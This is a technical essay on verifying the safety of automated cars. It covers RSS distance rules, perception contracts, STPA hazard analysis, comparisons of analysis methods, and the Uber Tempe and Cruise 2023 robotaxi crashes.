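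When both cars are travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 3, b = 5 and B = 8 m/s², the distance is 44 metres. If the follower can also brake at 8 m/s², 18 metres is enough. If the leader has better tyres and can brake at 10 m/s² while the follower can brake at only 5, the distance rises to 52 metres.

Each RSS rule consists of a condition, such as keeping this distance, and a proper response, such as braking at b. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, an introduction to the logic of RSS, requires the condition to depend only on current values, so that a car can check it at once. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) states that a proof must then show that no collision follows if the car starts the proper response while the condition is true. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) gives a machine-checked proof for cars travelling one behind the other.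 This proof is compositional because it treats each vehicle as a black box and assumes only that its software obeys the rule.

Proofs of this kind depend on their physical assumptions. Koopman and colleagues found that the original formula compares only the two vehicles' stopping points. For example, a car at 25 m/s that can brake at 9 m/s² is following a lorry at 15 m/s that can brake at no more than 4 m/s². Ignoring reaction time, the formula gives a minimum safe gap of 6.6 metres. But the car gains 10 metres on the lorry in the first two seconds of braking, so at that gap it would hit the lorry before reaching its calculated stopping point. Koopman and colleagues added a term for such cases.

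The values are harder to repair than the formula. The follower needs values for how hard the leader can brake and how hard it can brake itself, which changes with ice, slope, bends and worn brakes. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) acknowledges that nobody can ensure future safety without assumptions about other vehicles. Always assuming the worst is possible but impractical. If the follower allowed for ice under its own wheels (2 m/s²) and dry asphalt under the leader's, it would have to stay 149 metres behind at 90 km/h. But *VLM-CASE* (2026) cites studies in which values matched to average human driving were not always cautious enough for bad conditions.

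Koopman and colleagues propose dividing the operational design domain into small regions, such as "dry and flat" or "icy and downhill", and proving safety within each. The uncertainty is then whether the car has identified the right region.

RSS also assumes that the car has correctly located everything around it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues treat sensing errors separately and rely on at least two independent subsystems to detect each object. They calculate that directly demonstrating a fatality rate of one in a billion hours would take about a billion hours of driving, but that their design needs only about 100,000 hours of recorded data. The smaller figure depends on the subsystems rarely failing together, which separate tests of each cannot establish. In Tempe, the planner used a prediction that placed Elaine Herzberg outside the car's path for several seconds, and a distance rule applied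 to that prediction would have detected no violation.

### Contracts for learned perception

Researchers have tried to bring neural networks into such proofs. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, use a "perception contract", which assigns to every true state of the car a set of acceptable perception outputs. The contract must meet two conditions:

- Correctness: if perception's output is always in the acceptable set, the controller keeps the car safe.
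- Conformance: the real network's output is always in the acceptable set, in every state and environment that the contract covers.

Engineers can prove correctness mathematically, because it concerns only the controller and the car's motion. They can check conformance only on data, so that half of the contract is a generalisation from samples.

Other work puts probabilities on the uncertain half. Vin and colleagues built a simulated emergency-braking system with a radar, a laser sensor and a camera, and wrote separate contracts for perception, control and the brakes. They proved the control contract and assumed the brakes would perform as specified with at least 99% probability. They also assumed the radar and laser were accurate in the conditions their makers would vouch for. The planner received the median of the three readings, so perception was provably accurate in those conditions, which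 made up 35% of the cases. The team could therefore limit its testing to the other 65%.

After eight hours of simulation, the compositional method guaranteed that the car kept its distance with at least 94.59% probability. Testing the whole system for the same time guaranteed 91.55%, which the compositional method beat in only 15 minutes. Proofs may also be getting quicker to write. The team took a long time to write them by hand for the braking system, but Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, wrote those for a similarly complex drone in a few minutes. A proof checker verified them, so nobody had to trust the AI to get them right.

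Vin and colleagues combine two contracts that hold with probabilities p₁ and p₂ by using p₁ + p₂ − 1 as a lower bound, which is valid even if the failures share a cause. Small doubts add up, as in Bloomfield and Rushby's calculation for correlated claims, so twenty contracts that each hold with 99.9% probability guarantee only a 98% probability for the combination.

A guarantee of 94.59% is far too weak for a road vehicle, though it is a lower bound, so the actual system may do better. The sensors were also simple models that added errors to the true distance, and Vin and colleagues leave the gap between simulation and reality to future work. Their study shows that contracts can make testing more efficient, but it does not yet show that they can support a safety case for a real car.

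In *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025) used a real object detector, YOLO11, in the driving simulator CARLA. They divided the distance to an obstacle into bins and estimated a range for the probability of detection in each. They widened each range to allow for variation within the bin, then combined the results with a model of the braking controller to calculate a range for the probability of a crash.

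To check the calculation, they ran the complete system 500 times from 50 metres away at 20 m/s, and it crashed 330 times. The controller was unsafe, as the method had predicted. The calculated range contained the observed crash rate for every bin width they tried, while a simpler model that used only the average detection rate in each bin failed to predict that rate at any width. Evidence about perception, gathered separately at a constant 6 m/s, therefore supported a correct conclusion about the whole system once the calculation accounted for the uncertainty in that evidence.

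The result covers one stationary red car in one simulator. The guarantee also assumes that the detection rate varies within a bin by no more than a fitted curve predicts. Cleaveland and colleagues found this largely true in their tests but did not prove it. The model further assumes that each detection depends only on the state of the car, not on earlier detections, but a detector that misses an oddly dressed person in one frame will often miss them in the next. Weather also affects detection, so *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) builds a separate model of perception for each environmental condition.

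### What nobody wrote down

Contracts can reveal a conflict between two written statements, but not an interaction that neither statement mentions. Rushby notes that components designed in ignorance of each other will fit together only through luck or "unusual prescience". Software can search a simplified model of the design for ways it could go wrong, and so suggest assumptions that engineers had missed, but it searches only the behaviour that somebody put in the model. A model of the engine and reverser without the doors would not lead engineers to the missing signal.

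*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) argues that contracts are also insufficient if the interfaces between components do not preserve the meaning on which the contracts depend. For a distance, engineers can preserve the meaning by specifying the unit, the reference point and the time of measurement.

"Pedestrian detected" is much harder to specify, because no formula covers a child in a dinosaur costume, a man lying in the road, or a pair of legs visible under a van door. *Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) studies landing an aircraft by camera, where perception has to estimate where the aircraft is. The correct answer was a set of numbers, so the team could measure the error and discover conditions, such as a low sun, in which landing might be unsafe. Engineers can measure the position error for pedestrians in the same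 way, but only for people already labelled in the data.

Developers can partly avoid the problem by requiring perception to report anything solid and taller than 20 centimetres in the car's path, which would support the kind of fallback that Uber's software lacked. This requirement is much closer to a formal specification, and lidar can help check whether perception meets it, but it doesn't cover a pedestrian who is still on the kerb.

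### Checking assumptions on the road

Defenders of contracts can reply that a car can monitor its assumptions as it drives instead of relying on them unchecked. RSS suits this approach well. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* describes a design in which a complex planner normally drives, a simple controller carries out the proper response, and a switch hands control to the simple controller as soon as the safe distance is violated. The planner could then be an unverified neural network.

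Perception contracts are harder to monitor, because the check compares perception's output with the true state, which the car does not know. Miao and colleagues therefore work backwards from the output to all the states that could have produced it, then control the car as if the riskiest one were true. If a reported distance of 30 metres could come from a true distance of anywhere between 24 and 33, the car assumes 24.

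Miao and colleagues tested this on 45 simulated scenarios in which a camera-based cruise control had behaved unsafely. The correction kept the car safe in 33 of them (73%), and the corrected trips took only 2.8% longer on average. They attribute the 12 failures to real perception errors that fell outside the range learned from data. The monitor failed when the contract was false, which is the case one would most like it to catch.

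Some assumptions are easy to check, such as those about the age of a message, the car's speed or the amount of light. Others can't be checked until it is too late. A car may detect how slippery the road is only when it brakes hard. If it has planned for a dry road at 50 km/h and starts to respond to a pedestrian 22 metres away, but the road allows braking at only 5 m/s², it will hit her at about 23 km/h.

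False alarms limit how sensitive a monitor can be. A monitor that checks ten times a second and is wrong once in a million checks will raise a false alarm about every 28 hours of driving. A fleet of 1,000 cars on the road would have about 36 false alarms an hour, and each may make a car brake or stop in traffic for no reason. Rushby observes that monitors make failures rarer or less severe, often by turning a malfunction into a loss of function, but do not eliminate them. An aircraft with several layers of backup can cope well with a part that shuts down cleanly, but shutting down can itself be hazardous for a car in the fast lane of a motorway.

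## Safety as a control problem: how STPA works and what it has shown

Contracts let engineers check whether two written promises are compatible, but someone must first identify the right promises to write. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding safety requirements that nobody has written down. Nancy Leveson began developing it in 2004, and the 2018 handbook by Leveson and Thomas explains how to apply it.

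### Controllers and what they know

STPA is based on an accident model called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). Older models describe an accident as a chain of events. In one of the handbook's examples, moisture gets into a tank and corrodes it, the weakened metal bursts under pressure, and fragments injure people. Engineers prevent such an accident by breaking the chain, for instance with thicker metal or a barrier around the tank.

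STAMP treats an accident as a loss of control. The analyst starts from safety constraints, which are conditions the system must maintain, such as a minimum distance between a car and a cyclist. The analyst then works out what enforces each constraint and how that enforcement could fail. A constraint may be enforced by a software module, a driver, a company's training programme or a regulator.

Each of these controllers gives commands and receives feedback about their effects. It chooses its commands using a process model, which is its picture of the state of what it controls. Engineers call a person's process model a mental model. A process model can be wrong even when every sensor works. At Tempe, Uber's sensors detected Elaine Herzberg for nearly six seconds, but the software's process model mostly placed her outside the car's path.

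A control structure is a map of who or what controls what, with commands going down and feedback coming up. It shows information and authority, not physical connections. A line from air traffic control to a pilot means that controllers can instruct the pilot, not that the pilot will always follow the instructions.

Leveson and Thomas argue that chains of failures are a special case of STAMP, so methods built on it can find everything the older methods find. This is a reasonable claim about the model, since a failed brake is one way to lose control of a car, but an analyst using the model could still overlook brake failure.

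### STPA for a car and a cyclist

Suppose engineers are designing an automated car that must brake for cyclists who cross the road ahead of it. STPA has four steps.

The first step is to define the losses and hazards. The losses here are death or injury and damage to property. Two hazards could lead to them:

- H1: The car is too close and too fast to stop short of a cyclist crossing its path.
- H2: The car is slow or stationary in moving traffic although the road ahead is clear.

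The list leaves out "brake failure" because Leveson and Thomas keep individual components out of the hazards. They reason that naming causes this early makes it easier to overlook less obvious ones. They also suggest listing no more than about seven to ten hazards. Reversing each hazard gives a safety constraint, so H1 becomes a requirement that the car can always stop short of a crossing cyclist.

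The second step is to draw the control structure. This table gives a simple version.

| Controller | Commands | Feedback | What its process model must include |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating company | Speed limits and software updates for the car | Trip logs and reports of hard braking | How often the car has trouble with cyclists |
| Planner | Deceleration, sent to the brake controller | List of tracked objects, speed of the car | Where the cyclist is, where she is heading and whether the car can stop |
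| Brake controller | Pressure, sent to the brakes | Wheel speeds | Whether the wheels are slipping |

The detector and tracker are part of the planner's feedback, so they do not appear as controllers. In the handbook's method, analysts work out what feedback a controller needs from its responsibilities. The planner is responsible for braking for cyclists, so it needs feedback on whether a cyclist is still coming. But if she disappears from the list of tracked objects, the list doesn't show whether she has gone away or is just out of sight. Analysts can sometimes find such a gap just by drawing the control structure.

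In the third step, the analyst looks for unsafe control actions, commands that lead to a hazard in some context. There are four types.

| Type | Example for the planner's braking command | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The planner does not command braking when a cyclist is about to cross in front of the car | H1 |
| Given | The planner commands hard braking when nobody is crossing and a van is close behind | H2 |
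| Given too early, too late or in the wrong order | The planner commands braking when the car is already too close to the cyclist to stop | H1 |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The planner ends braking while a cyclist is still heading for the car's path | H1 |
| | The planner keeps the car stationary after the cyclist has crossed, with traffic approaching from behind | H2 |

Braking too gently belongs to the second type because the planner gives the command but at the wrong strength. Each entry has to describe the real situation, not the controller's internal model of it. "The planner ends braking because the cyclist is no longer on its list" includes a cause, which belongs in the fourth step.

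Leveson and Thomas call the four types "provably complete". This is plausible, because a command is either absent or present, and if it is present, its content, timing or duration can be wrong. The analysis can still be incomplete, because the analyst may overlook a controller, a command or a context.

In *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*, Thomas (2012) tried to make the search for hazardous contexts more systematic. Analysts at the time were applying STPA without a rigorous procedure. Thomas proposed listing the variables in a controller's process model, then checking whether giving or withholding a command is hazardous for each combination of values.

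Suppose the cyclist can be absent, visible or hidden, the car may or may not have room to stop, and another vehicle may or may not be close behind. That makes 12 contexts, and the analyst checks both braking and not braking in each. But if the analyst records only whether a cyclist is present, there are eight contexts, and the analyst never considers the case of a hidden cyclist. The procedure ensures that the analyst checks every combination of the chosen variables, but someone still has to choose them.

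The fourth step is to explain how each unsafe control action could happen, and how the car could still reach a hazardous state after a correct command. Some of these causal scenarios involve a failure, such as a cracked camera lens that makes the detector miss the cyclist. In others, a correct command has too little effect. On wet leaves, for example, the brake controller may reduce brake pressure to keep the wheels from locking, so the car takes longer to stop than the planner calculated.

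In the most interesting scenarios for this example, the planner stops braking too soon. Suppose the cyclist approaches from a side street at 18 km/h, and a parked lorry hides her for two seconds. The tracker deletes any object it has not detected for one second. The planner returns the vehicle to normal speed when no object on the tracker's list is going to cross its path.

| Time | Speed of the car | Distance to the cyclist's path | Event |
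|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 50 km/h | 40 m | The car starts braking at 3 m/s² |
| 0.5 s | 45 km/h | 33 m | The lorry hides the cyclist |
| 1.5 s | 34 km/h | 23 m | The tracker deletes her, and the car accelerates at 2 m/s² |
| 2.5 s | 41 km/h | 12 m | She reappears, 5 metres from the car's path |
| 3.0 s | 45 km/h | 6 m | The car starts braking at 8 m/s² |
| 3.6 s | 26 km/h | 0 m | The car hits her |

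If the car had simply continued its gentle braking, it would have stopped 8 metres short of her path.

No component failed, and each could pass every test of its own specification. The camera could not see through a lorry. The tracker followed its deletion rule, which keeps the car from braking for people who are no longer there. The planner accelerated because its list showed a clear road, and the brakes delivered the deceleration the planner requested.

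The analysis therefore leads to a new constraint. If a cyclist was heading for the car's path when she went out of sight, the car must remain able to stop before the point where their paths would cross until there is evidence that she is no longer coming. No single module's specification would contain this constraint, because the tracker's does not cover stopping distances, the planner's covers only objects on the list, and the brake controller's does not cover cyclists.

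Once engineers have the constraint, they can divide it into requirements for individual components. The tracker could mark a lost object as hidden instead of deleting it, and the planner could treat hidden cyclists as still approaching. Both requirements could then go into the kind of contracts described in the previous section.

### Hazards without probabilities

Under the new constraint, the car will sometimes wait needlessly for a cyclist who has got off her bicycle behind the lorry, and STPA provides no way to calculate how often.

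STPA deliberately leaves out estimates of likelihood. Leveson and Thomas describe it as a worst-case method, in which an unsafe control action stays on the list however unlikely it seems and whatever safeguards exist. This prevents engineers from dismissing a hazard because of an optimistic estimate. But a manufacturer must also show regulators that the remaining risk is acceptable and decide which scenarios to deal with first.

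One reply is to get the ratings from another method. In a study at the supplier Continental, Abdulkhaleq and colleagues rated the hazards from STPA's first step using the procedure in ISO 26262, then returned to STPA to look for unsafe control actions and their causes. This division of work is sensible, but ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, and nothing malfunctioned in the cyclist example. For a case like that, engineers would need to estimate from road data how often parked vehicles hide approaching cyclists, and for how long.

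The Continental team identified 24 accidents, 176 hazards, 27 unsafe control actions and 129 scenarios. The 176 hazards are far more than the handbook, published a year later, recommends. One of them is that the vehicle lost steering control because it received a wrong torque value, but under the handbook's rules the wrong value is a cause and belongs in the fourth step. Totals like these depend heavily on how finely the analysts divide things up, so they are a poor measure of how thorough an analysis was.

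Abdulkhaleq and colleagues showed that a supplier can apply STPA to a real design for a fully automated car, and they concluded that the method was effective and efficient. But they reported no results from another method on the same design, so the study can't show whether an older method would have found the same problems.

### Comparisons with older methods

The two main alternatives to STPA are fault tree analysis and failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA). A fault tree starts with an unwanted event and works backwards to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Bell Laboratories developed the method in 1961 for the Minuteman missile. In an example from its original study, a hot-water tank ruptures if the relief valve fails and something also keeps the gas burning. In FMEA, the analyst works forwards, asking how each component could fail and tracing the consequences.

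Thomas criticises fault trees for giving little guidance on how to find the causes to include. One published tree for an aircraft collision-avoidance system covered the cases where no alert appears and where the air traffic controller takes an alert for a false alarm, but left out the case where the controller doesn't notice the alert.

Leveson and Thomas claim that in every evaluation, STPA found all the causal scenarios that the traditional methods found, and many more, with much less time and money. They report that in some cases, analysts studied a system that had already had an accident, without being told about it, and only STPA revealed the cause. This is a good kind of test, but their handbook gives no figures and refers readers to presentations at MIT's STPA workshops. Leveson and Thomas also created and extended the method, so their claim needs independent support.

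The clearest counterexample is *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017), which applied both methods to a system that warns drivers of a collision ahead and brakes if they do not respond. FMEA found 21 hazards and STPA found 22. The study counts 13 as common to both, 8 as unique to FMEA and 9 as unique to STPA.

The hazards that only FMEA found included two that the analyst scored at 80 on a risk scale from 1 to 125: a failure to switch from automatic to manual braking and a failure to switch back. One would expect STPA to catch both, because they concern who controls the brakes. FMEA also found that a slow operating system could lead to a crash and that an attacker could pose as a sensor.

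STPA described causes in more detail than FMEA, especially for delayed or missing messages, because its four types of unsafe control action prompt the analyst to consider timing. Some of the hazards that only STPA found involved interactions between components, while none of those found only by FMEA did. But FMEA found about as many software problems as STPA, and Sulaman and colleagues concluded that the two methods gave similar results.

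Only one person applied each method. The FMEA analyst had 20 years of industrial experience, while the STPA analyst had about five years of research experience. A better analyst would arguably have noticed the switch between automatic and manual braking, which the STPA analyst missed. But if the results depend on the analyst, it is hard to promise that STPA will find everything FMEA does.

The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many hazards both methods missed. Two STPA hazards each match two FMEA hazards. Counting each of those FMEA pairs as one hazard leaves 19 from FMEA, of which STPA found 11, or 58%. If STPA found the same share of all the system's hazards, its 22 would be 58% of a total of about 38. The two methods together found 30, so about eight would remain undiscovered. The real number could well be higher, because some hazards are easy to find by any method, which inflates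 the overlap.

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, had more participants, though all 21 were students. They divided the students into three groups of seven. Each group used all three methods, each time on a different system: train doors, anti-lock brakes or an aircraft collision-avoidance system. The students did not know what the researchers expected to find.

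| Method | Average share of safety requirements found | Average share of requirement types found | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 63% | 94 minutes |
| Fault tree | 23% | 40% | 88 minutes |

The differences in the share of requirements were statistically significant. STPA took 23% longer than FMEA but produced 36% more requirements, so it was no less efficient. The students found it about as easy to use as the other methods.

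Abdulkhaleq and Wagner describe the first column as each method's share of all the requirements that any method found. A requirement found by two methods should count toward both shares, so any overlap would bring the total of the three shares above 100%. The total is exactly 100%. Either the methods never found the same requirement, which seems unlikely, or the researchers counted duplicates separately. If they counted duplicates separately, the column shows that groups using STPA listed more requirements, but not that they missed fewer.

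The times do not support the handbook's claim that STPA is much cheaper. Sessions were limited to two hours, and the groups using STPA took almost all of that time and might have continued. However, the participants were beginners working on small systems. They may not represent professionals, who might save time later by finding design problems early. There were also only nine group reports, three for each method. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner were not entirely neutral, because they had their own extension of STPA and later led the Continental study.

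These studies suggest that STPA is a good way to find interaction and timing problems, but that replacing FMEA with it would be unwise. Using both methods on the collision-warning system identified about 40% more hazards than using either alone.

### Eight explanations of the Tempe crash

Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory (CAST) applies STAMP to past accidents. The analyst reconstructs the control structure, then asks which constraints it failed to enforce and why.

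Stanton (2019), in *Models and Methods for Collision Analysis*, used CAST and seven other methods to analyse the Tempe crash. The RAC Foundation, a British transport research charity, had asked for advice on how to investigate road crashes. The NTSB's final report was not yet available, so Stanton worked from the preliminary report and news coverage.

The fault tree combined three conditions: the pedestrian crossed at an inappropriate place, Uber had switched off Volvo's automatic braking, and the operator reacted too late. It listed immediate influences below these, including the brick path on the median and the operator's eight-hour shifts alone in the car.

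CAST identified organizational and regulatory factors that the fault tree did not include: the lack of government rules and industry standards for testing automated vehicles, Volvo's decision to let Uber disable its safety system, and weaknesses in Uber's training and procedures. The NTSB later supported one of these additions when it named Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing as a contributing factor.

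Neither analysis found that Uber's software discarded a pedestrian's tracking history whenever it reclassified her, because investigators had not yet published this. CAST prompted Stanton to look at more organisations, but it could not supply missing facts about the software. A fault tree could also have included a branch for weak regulation, although the method does not prompt the analyst to add one.

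Stanton and two other human-factors specialists then rated the eight methods. They judged AcciMap the best overall, though they did not produce a full ranking. AcciMap is a diagram that links decisions and events across levels, from government down to the equipment and the road. Only AcciMap and CAST covered every level, and the raters considered AcciMap quick and easy to use but CAST slow and difficult.

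The raters judged the scientific evidence for reliability and validity to be high for fault trees and medium for AcciMap, and entered "N/A" for CAST. Reliability matters because two analysts who use the same method on the same crash should reach similar conclusions.

These ratings are expert opinions and do not measure how well each method explains accidents. Some of the criteria also favoured AcciMap, the top-rated method. One set was seven principles of accident causation taken from the work of Rasmussen, who created AcciMap, and Stanton acknowledges that its high score on them is no surprise.

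### Can an analysis be complete?

Yang, Di and colleagues argue in *Identifying Effective STPA Control Structures to Characterize SOTIF Areas 1,2,3, and 4* that STPA brings engineers closer to knowing when they have found every hazard. They worked on a Level 3 system for motorway driving. Engineers who start with a list of traffic scenarios can never know whether the list is complete. Yang and colleagues instead derive scenarios from the control structure and a model of the driving environment, and write that completeness is then "no longer theoretically impossible".

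This replaces an endless list with a finite model, which is easier to review. However, the analysis can be complete only relative to that model. If the model of the environment contains cyclists but no parked lorries, the analysis will never identify the collision described above.

Yang and colleagues' own results show how far a real project can be from completeness. The 13 hazards and 24 control flows they report cover only the controllers that choose the destination and follow the planned path. These figures exclude the controller that selects manoeuvres, which they consider the most critical for safety.

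### Learned components

A neural network does not fit easily into a control structure. The analyst can draw it as one box and list the unsafe commands that could result from its output, but in the fourth step the analyst must explain why those commands happen. For a network, the cause may be training data that engineers collected years earlier.

*STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 31 papers that applied STPA to systems with machine learning. Two included the development process in the control structure, and the other 29 covered only the system in operation. None analysed the learned model's internals.

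Qi and colleagues therefore proposed DeepSTPA, an extension that adds control loops for preparing data and for training, evaluating and deploying the model. It can also represent the model's individual layers. In the cyclist example, the team that releases the detector would become a controller, with test scores as its feedback. Releasing a detector whose training data contains very few cyclists partly hidden by vehicles would be an unsafe control action. If the test set has the same gap, the team will not see the problem in the scores.

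This part of the extension seems useful because engineers can act on what they find by collecting more data. The benefit of representing layers is less clear. Nobody can specify what a middle layer should output when a cyclist is half hidden, so it is hard to say when that output is unsafe.

Qi and colleagues demonstrated DeepSTPA on an automatic braking system with a learned controller. They compared the result with an earlier STPA analysis of automatic braking, mainly by how many control actions each method could represent. DeepSTPA was bound to do well on this measure because it adds loops to the original structure. The comparison does not show whether the extra findings would prevent accidents. A later extension, UniSTPA, applies STPA to end-to-end driving models.

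### Language models as analysts

Much of STPA consists of filling in tables, which language models can do quickly. Qi and colleagues found one study, from 2023, that combined STPA with ChatGPT. Models have improved a great deal since then, so its results would be weak evidence of what current models can do.

The number of unsafe control actions a language model lists would be a poor measure of its ability, because a model can easily produce hundreds of plausible ones. The blind test that the handbook describes would be better. Evaluators would give the model the design of a system that later had an accident and check whether its analysis includes the cause. The accident must not be in the model's training data, which probably rules out Tempe because the NTSB's reports are public, but a manufacturer could use its own unpublished incidents.

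Such a test should also count false leads. If a model lists 500 scenarios and an engineer needs ten minutes to assess each, the review takes about 83 hours. This could still be worthwhile if the list includes a hazard that everyone else missed. A model might help most by suggesting contexts, such as the parked lorry, since no procedure tells the analyst which ones to consider.

### Several machines at once

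In *Identifying hazardous system behaviour*, Baumgart and Punnekkat applied STPA to a quarry where a fleet of driverless vehicles carries crushed rock. A central system normally controls the fleet, but a person on site can take over one vehicle by remote control. The central system then tells that vehicle to leave the fleet and obey the remote. If it sends this message by mistake, the vehicle may keep moving with nobody controlling it.

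STPA found 15 unsafe control actions in a simplified version of the system, including this hazard. But Baumgart and Punnekkat criticise it for examining one command at a time, which they argue makes it impossible to find hazards that come from combined commands, cascading failures or machines with conflicting information about the current situation. For instance, the central system might record that a person is controlling a vehicle while the remote shows that the central system has taken back control.

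"Impossible" is too strong, because the handbook allows the context of an unsafe control action to include earlier commands and the states of other controllers. An analyst could therefore write down this disagreement as a context, but would have to think of it first, which is difficult. If each of ten vehicles can be in one of four modes, the fleet has more than a million possible combinations, too many to go through by hand.

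Baumgart and Punnekkat add Petri nets to STPA for this reason. A Petri net is a mathematical model of a system's possible states and the events that move it from one to another. Engineers can use it to check whether the machines could reach contradictory states or all end up waiting for each other, and whether a vehicle can always get to a safe state.

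## When the fallback manoeuvre causes the harm: the 2023 Cruise crash

Checking that a vehicle can always reach a safe state helps only if engineers have correctly identified which states are safe. For automated cars, they usually treat the minimal risk condition as the safe state. A car reaches it through a minimal risk manoeuvre, typically by stopping in its lane or pulling over.

The term "minimal risk condition" suggests a lower risk than SAE's definition requires. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that the definition requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, not the lowest possible risk. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, describe the condition as the least risky state in the current situation, which may still not be safe. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) adds that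 a car has to analyse its surroundings to minimise risk. Any manoeuvre can end in a minimal risk condition, including one made without that analysis.

Whether a car should stay put or pull over depends on what is around it and under it, as these examples show.

| Situation | Staying put | Pulling over |
|---|---|---|
| Another car has clipped the robotaxi's side on a fast road | Following traffic may hit it | Usually safer |
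| A scooter rider has fallen beside the robotaxi | Safer until the rider is clear | A wheel may run over the rider |
| A pedestrian is under the robotaxi | Safer until rescuers arrive | The robotaxi drags the pedestrian |
| The robotaxi has stopped on a railway crossing | A train may hit it | Safer if the way ahead is clear |

On 2 October 2023, a driverless robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, pulled over in San Francisco with a pedestrian underneath it. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) reports that she survived severe injuries.

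### How the pedestrian came to be under the car

The most detailed account comes from a Cruise filing (2024) containing a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Cruise hired both firms, and Koopman advises readers to assume that their reports present the company as favourably as possible. But Exponent worked from the car's logs and video, so its timings are probably reliable.

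The robotaxi and a human-driven Nissan were waiting side by side at a red light. After the light turned green, a woman entered the crosswalk on the far side of the junction against her signal. She crossed the robotaxi's lane and stopped in front of the Nissan because oncoming traffic blocked her way. This timeline combines Exponent's findings with Koopman's readings of Exponent's graphs.

| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | Robotaxi's speed (mph) | Event |
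|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | 5.5 | The woman enters the crosswalk |
| −5.3 | 13.5 | She leaves the robotaxi's lane |
| −4.8 | | The predicted paths of the woman and the Nissan suggest a collision |
| −2.9 | 17.6 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph |
| −0.78 | 18.4 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, 21.5 feet (6.6 metres) ahead |
| −0.25 | 19.1 | The software commands braking and steering |
| 0 | 18.6 | The robotaxi hits her |
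| 0.23 | | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | 0 | It stops |
| 1.83 | | It starts to pull over |
| 5.8 | | A mismatch between the wheels' rotation triggers another stop |
| 8.8 | 0 | It comes to rest |

Exponent calculated that the robotaxi could have avoided hitting her by commanding the brakes 0.78 seconds before impact. That was the moment she landed in its lane, so the software would have needed to react instantly. However, the Nissan had hit her about two seconds earlier, in view of the robotaxi's cameras. The software had predicted both of their paths but had checked them only for conflicts with the robotaxi's own path.

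Exponent also writes that the robotaxi might not have avoided her even if it had reacted to the Nissan's collision, but this is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own figures. The robotaxi travelled about 23 metres before hitting her. If it had started braking gently, at 3 m/s², half a second after the Nissan's collision, it would have stopped within about 14 metres. Exponent's judgement that a human driver would probably have hit her too is more plausible, because it assumes the driver would take two to three seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night.

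### Why the robotaxi moved again

The robotaxi stopped for about a twentieth of a second. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), filed with the US road safety regulator NHTSA, the software was designed to make the car pull over after many collisions and stay put after others, depending on who or what else was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed.

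The software classified this impact as a collision with the side of the car. To locate an impact, it used the tracks of nearby objects from just before the collision. At that point, according to Exponent, the lidars used for this tracking could detect only the woman's raised leg, which was bent out towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car instead of in front of it. It rated a side impact as less severe, and had the car pull over instead of making an emergency stop.

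The robotaxi made a second mistake. It was already in the outermost lane, where the pullover was supposed to end, but its software did not accept the location because the map mislabelled the lane's edge. With a correct map, the car would presumably have stayed where it was, even though it had misclassified the collision.

Instead, the car dragged the woman about 20 feet (6 metres), at up to 7.7 mph (12 km/h). This is consistent with a Cruise engineer's estimate of one to two car lengths, made the same night from data sent to the company's remote staff. Her lower legs were visible to a camera on the left side of the car throughout. The software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them.

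The car stopped because her body was resisting its motion, which made one rear wheel turn out of step with the others. The software treated the mismatch as a sign that the car could no longer drive normally. Otherwise the car might have gone much further. Quinn Emanuel reports that Cruise's cars would travel up to 100 feet (30 metres) or a full block while looking for a place to pull over.

### The situation the rule was made for

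Pulling over is a good response when another car clips the robotaxi's side and no pedestrian is involved, because a robotaxi that stays in its lane blocks traffic and could be hit again. Koopman suggests that criticism of stranded robotaxis may have influenced Cruise's design. Like Uber's one-second pause before emergency braking, the pull-over rule was reasonable for the case its designers probably had in mind.

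The rule is harder to defend when the car may have hit a person. Cruise's collision software treated anything that was not a motor vehicle or other large object as a possible person. The rule therefore let the car drive on after hitting someone if the impact seemed to be at the side and not too severe.

A person beside the car may also be in danger when it moves. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) describes how an e-scooter rider ran into a stopped Zoox robotaxi in San Francisco in May 2025 and fell next to it. The robotaxi then started to move, but did not touch the rider. At speeds below 0.5 metres per second, its software could lose track of someone lying beside it. Zoox updated the software on all 270 affected vehicles. So even if Cruise's software had correctly identified a side impact, the car should have waited to move until it had located the person and confirmed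 that they were clear.

### Was this simply a perception failure?

Arguably, the fallback was fine and perception was to blame. If the software had located the woman in front of the car, the car would have made an emergency stop and stayed there. Exponent identified the software's error about the impact location as the root cause of the second movement, and Cruise fixed it by updating the collision detection subsystem.

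Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the crash. The car made the second movement because the software misjudged where the woman was. Exponent concluded that the software's trouble recognising her as a pedestrian was not the cause, because the car would have responded in the same way to any unidentified object.

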